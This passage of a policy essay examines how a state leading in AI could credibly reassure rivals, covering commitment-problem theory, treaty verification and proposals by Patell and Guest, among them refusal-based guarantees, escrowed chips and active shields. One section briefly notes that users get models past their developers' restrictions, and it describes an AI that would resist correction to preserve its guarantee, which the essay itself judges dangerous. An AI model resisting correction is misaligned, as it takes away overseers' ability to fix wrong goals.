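The draft treaty would restrict research that would produce better algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would risk leaking sensitive information. Restricting research would add to that risk, because inspectors would question scientists about their ideas. Barnett adds that a government unwilling to open its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open a classified research programme.

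Better algorithms weaken some checks more than others. If B fears that A will use AI to make a nerve agent, a hidden site that can train last year's best model is a serious danger, and such a site needs fewer chips every year. If B fears that A will pull far ahead in AI, it has to compare A's hidden chips with its own. A published algorithm helps both sides, so 1,000 hidden chips will not overtake 100,000 that B runs openly. A could still pull ahead if it kept a much better algorithm secret, or if its hidden models could improve their successors faster than B's researchers could improve B's models.

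## Can a promise hold once one state is far ahead?

Even if state B could confirm what all of state A's computers were doing, it would know only about the present. If AI later put A far ahead, A might have good reason to break its earlier promises, and B might be too weak to hold A to them. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a credible promise that one will later have reason to break. Better information does not solve it, because A may be sincere when it makes the promise and still break it later.

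### Why knowing a rival's intentions is not enough

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when war destroys things and both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on the division that fighting would probably produce. A common explanation is that each side hides its strength and resolve. Powell thinks this explains some wars but not others. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, and war became more likely as Britain learned them. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, he didn't "see any way of accommodating him".

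Powell therefore asks why states would fight when neither is hiding anything. Suppose A and B divide something worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the total. If B fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80, or 40 a year. But A is growing stronger and will soon have a 90% chance of winning. A could then expect 72 a year from a war, so it will accept nothing less, leaving B at most 28. If B cares enough about future years, it will do better by fighting now.

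Both would prefer a permanent even split of 50 each. A can sincerely offer this, but once A is strong it will have reason to demand 72, and both governments know this. So B attacks even though it has no grounds to doubt A's honesty. With these numbers, B would wait if A's chance of winning were going to stay below 75%. Powell finds more generally that such wars require a shift in power that is large and rapid compared with what war would destroy. If the same shift took thirty years, B would enjoy good terms in the meantime and might value them more than a distant loss.

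The damage that war does can therefore help a promise hold. If a war would destroy half of the total, B could expect only 25 from fighting now. Later, even if A were certain to win, it could gain only 50 by fighting, so B could keep the other 50 and would do better to wait. But a decisive strategic advantage would let A win without serious loss. A could then take all 100, so B would do better to fight now for its expected 25. B therefore needs to know whether an AI lead would give A that kind of advantage.

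### Strength makes assurances harder to believe

Even without a sudden shift in power, a strong state has trouble convincing others that it will leave them alone. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A state that would probably win a war can easily come back with another demand. In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly describes a related "assurance dilemma", arguing that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment even if it complies.

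Cebul and his co-authors tested their theory in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

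When China was stronger, participants rated its threat about 0.4 points more credible on a scale from 0 to 4, and its assurance about 0.2 points less credible. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.35 points, more than offsetting the loss from China's strength, and left the threat about as credible as before. The record also made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

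This is encouraging for a powerful state that behaves well, but the participants were members of the public, and the stronger China was stronger in only one region. Cebul and colleagues also acknowledge that a reputation can remove doubt about a state's character without solving a commitment problem. It solves the problem only if the state would lose more by ruining its reputation than it would gain by breaking the promise. States also remember broken promises. Muammar Gaddafi sought American assurances before he gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States intervened against his regime.

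### What changes when a state becomes dominant

Patell and Guest use "trampling" for a dominant state's threat to another country's survival. They name two obstacles to a believable American promise not to trample anyone, the type shift problem and the power shift problem. The power shift problem is that what Washington does today, while other countries can still hurt it, may be a poor guide to what it would do if they couldn't. Penalties that look severe now may also become trivial. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine worth a tenth of today's economy would be worth only a hundredth of the new one.

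A damaged reputation may not deter a dominant state from breaking a promise, because it might no longer need the governments that would refuse to trade, ally or negotiate with it afterwards. Patell and Guest think that breaking a promise would still have some downside, since a country might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this alone would make a promise believable.

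In their mathematical model, a restrained A and an aggressive A will both make the promise and keep it if breaking it automatically brings a penalty at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain by trampling B. B is then safe without learning which kind of state it faces, whereas a separating signal would work by revealing this. However, somebody has to be able to impose the penalty on a state that has become dominant.

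A more ambitious possibility is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling impossible. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, or that they would refuse to use them whatever their operators asked. They name four difficulties:

- Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse. Users already get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, so even an honest effort might fail.
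- Rivals would find the guarantee hard to verify, both for the systems they knew about and for any that the United States had kept secret.
- A guarantee would have to cover civilian discoveries that weapons designers might later use, which would block a great deal of useful science.
- Each AI system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee, and so on through every generation.

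Building an AI system that protected its guarantee for ever would be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this one would resist some corrections. Somebody could also use the same method to lock in a bad principle.

### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest also propose a package of measures that need no technical breakthrough. They think each would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might be enough. Their account of American law and policy dates from February 2026.

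Diplomacy comes first, although private assurances provide almost no evidence of a state's intentions. Regular meetings can still let officials learn whether a rival believes their assurances, renew them as governments change, and point out where American AI would benefit other countries, for example by helping to eradicate a disease. Officials can also use the meetings to negotiate stronger measures. But Washington might discover only after an attack that its assurances had failed.

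The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Anyone with the weights could train the principle out of the model, so its value would lie mostly in the procedure around it. The government could require an audit whenever someone removed the principle, restrict the altered model to a few people, and change the specification only through a public process. A rival might then notice a change to the specification, but it would not see a classified programme ignoring the procedure.

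Presidents could appoint officials whose careers show that they care about sovereignty and the measured use of force. This may reassure rivals who study such appointments closely. But officials leave, and an official who showed restraint when states were evenly matched might behave differently with overwhelming power.

Other measures concern Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's security arrangements for its most sensitive technology. The defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting for such a programme, so that only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees learn about it. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding this for weapons derived from AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. More members of Congress would then know about a programme and could object. A rival would learn that members of Congress were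 overseeing the programme, but not what they saw.

Congress could also take back some of its authority over war. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered limited attacks without its approval. The executive branch argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that its strikes in Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. Several bills would have required presidents to consult Congress, but none had passed.

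Whether such a bill covered attacks by autonomous systems would depend on its wording. A 2014 proposal defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An autonomous attack that ended in an afternoon could fail both parts of that definition. The rules on covert action also have gaps. A president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins. But in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell nobody until later, and Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

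Closing these gaps would probably make a surprise attack harder, since everyone the president had to consult could object or leak the plan. But a law requiring a vote before any attack on China would do little to reassure Beijing if it expected Congress to approve.

### How a promise can reveal a weapon

Some of these measures could frighten the rival they were meant to calm. Patell and Guest suggest that if the Pentagon suddenly changed its rules on secret programmes to cover AI-derived weapons, Chinese analysts might ask why it needed to. They give a similar warning about revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

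Some invented numbers show how the harm could outweigh the benefit. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is close to a decisive AI-derived weapon, and a 40% chance that Washington would use it against China. Beijing then sees a 4% chance of being attacked with it. Suppose also that a government close to such a weapon is three times as likely to announce the new rules as one that isn't. When Washington announces them, Beijing's estimate that the United States is close rises from 10% to 25%. Even if the rules also lower Beijing's estimate that Washington would use the weapon from 40% to 30%, the chance of attack it sees has risen to 7.5%.

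Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a rule change is weak evidence of a decisive weapon rather than a lesser one. Washington could weaken that evidence further by changing the rules for all secret programmes at once, or by changing them well before anyone thought such a weapon was near. A rival could infer little from an early rule about what is in the laboratory, but the rule would have to last longer, which would make it more vulnerable to a change of government.

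### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three much more speculative devices for use if the package is not enough. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today, and are not sure that it should.

The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until it had them and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The chips could sit permanently in a country over which the United States had little control, while Americans used them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But the deposit might look small to a country that AI had made far richer, and a dominant state might take it back by force. It would have to seize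 the chips at the same moment as it attacked its rival, though, which is harder than doing either alone.

Active shields, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1987 book on nanotechnology, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are a modest precedent, although they restrain individual soldiers and not the government that owns the weapons. B would have to be sure that the shields were real, that they made up most of A's arsenal, and that A was not building ordinary weapons to replace them. The shields would also have to detect attacks correctly. A might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and B might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating the rules, each side would want tests that it secretly knew how to fool.

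Disabling a weapon outside a permitted area would be a simpler restriction, because a missile can determine its location more easily than who started a war. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile could neither attack that rival nor retaliate against it, so the restriction suits weapons that a country does not rely on for deterrence.

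Under automatic degradation, a first strike by the United States would trigger a switch that took away something it valued, such as power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a comparable rule. If a participant reported serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A switch would act faster than diplomats, but a rival could shut down American defences by forging evidence of an American attack. Giving someone the power to stop the switch would reduce that danger, though a dominant state might pressure that person. The dominant state could also build new systems without switches.

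These devices need either a third party that can stand up to the strongest state in the world or a machine that neither side can fool. They also carry a political risk that Patell and Guest leave for later research. A country that can bind itself convincingly may face demands to commit to much more than respecting its rivals' survival.

### Disputes about the danger itself

Some writers think attempts at reassurance are hopeless. Patell and Guest quote Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja as claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In a 2025 strategy paper, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

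In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) replies that the MAIM threat is not believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack. If he is right, the case for relying on MAIM is weaker, but preventive war is also less attractive, which leaves more room for reassurance.

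An attack might not solve the attacker's problem either. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the standard theory does not explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If B destroyed A's data centres and A rebuilt them, B would face the same danger a few years later, and A would have a new grievance.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. In Powell's terms, a leader whose rival is catching up is a declining state, with reason to act before it loses its lead. An American promise not to exploit a lead would therefore be hardest to keep when China was about to catch up. Patell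 and Guest's package would have to cover attacks on a competitor's data centres as well as threats to its survival.

Others doubt that any state can gain a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, where Guest works, argues that even a state with superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A state can limit cyberattacks by keeping its nuclear command systems off outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones would probably fail to block every missile launcher, and dozens of warheads might survive. If so, attacking a nuclear power would be ruinous for A however far ahead it was, and fear of retaliation would hold A to its promise. This would protect China's survival better than that of a country without nuclear weapons. A might still bully a nuclear rival over trade or territory.

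These are judgements about technology that nobody has built, and leaders may act on their beliefs about it whether or not the beliefs are right. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) concludes from RAND's research on preventive attack that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become would prepare them for it, but might also raise the risk of war, because the risk depends on their believing it. Keeping leaders ignorant seems worse, since they could learn about it suddenly in the middle of a crisis.

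### When partial reassurance is enough

B's doubts about whether A can get a decisive advantage and whether A would use it make A's task easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B would lose 1,000 if it were trampled and 200 if it fought a preventive war. Patell and Guest's model then implies that B will attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 200 / 1,000, or 20%.

In the table, B at first thinks there is a 40% chance that A would use a decisive advantage against it. A's measures lower this to 30%.

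| What B believes about a decisive advantage | Chance that A gets one | Chance of being trampled, before A's measures | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible, and A is certain to get it | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| It is probably possible (80%), and A would probably get it (75%) | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| It is probably impossible (30% chance), and A might not get it (50%) | 15% | 6% | 4.5% |

The same measures fail to prevent a war in the top row, prevent one in the middle row, and aren't needed to prevent one in the bottom row. A doesn't have to convince B that it is benign, since in the middle row B still thinks there is almost a one in three chance that A would trample it if it could.

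If B's attack had only a 50% chance of removing the danger, B would have to put the probability of that danger above 40% for attacking to make sense. The measures would then be enough even in the top row. B could also make itself less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this kind of resilience to the United States as an alternative to winning or restricting the race. If resilience halved the harm B expected, B's threshold for attacking would also double to 40%.

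The promise also needs to last only as long as A's lead. Suppose B believes that A is certain to get a decisive advantage and is restrained today, but that each year there is a 5% chance that an aggressive government takes power in A. The chance of this happening is about 19% over four years and 23% over five. Waiting makes sense for B if it expects to catch up within four years, but not if it expects to need five. Anything that shortens A's lead therefore helps reassure B, but an American government that wants to stay ahead may be reluctant to accept a shorter lead.

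B would need to see a much higher risk to start a war than to start a crash AI programme. If such a programme could remove the danger at a cost of 20, B would start one whenever it put the chance of being trampled above 2%. B's estimate is above 2% in every row of the table, even after A's measures. A could therefore do enough to avert a preventive war and still leave B racing to catch up, moving its laboratories underground and taking risks with its own AI that it would otherwise have avoided.
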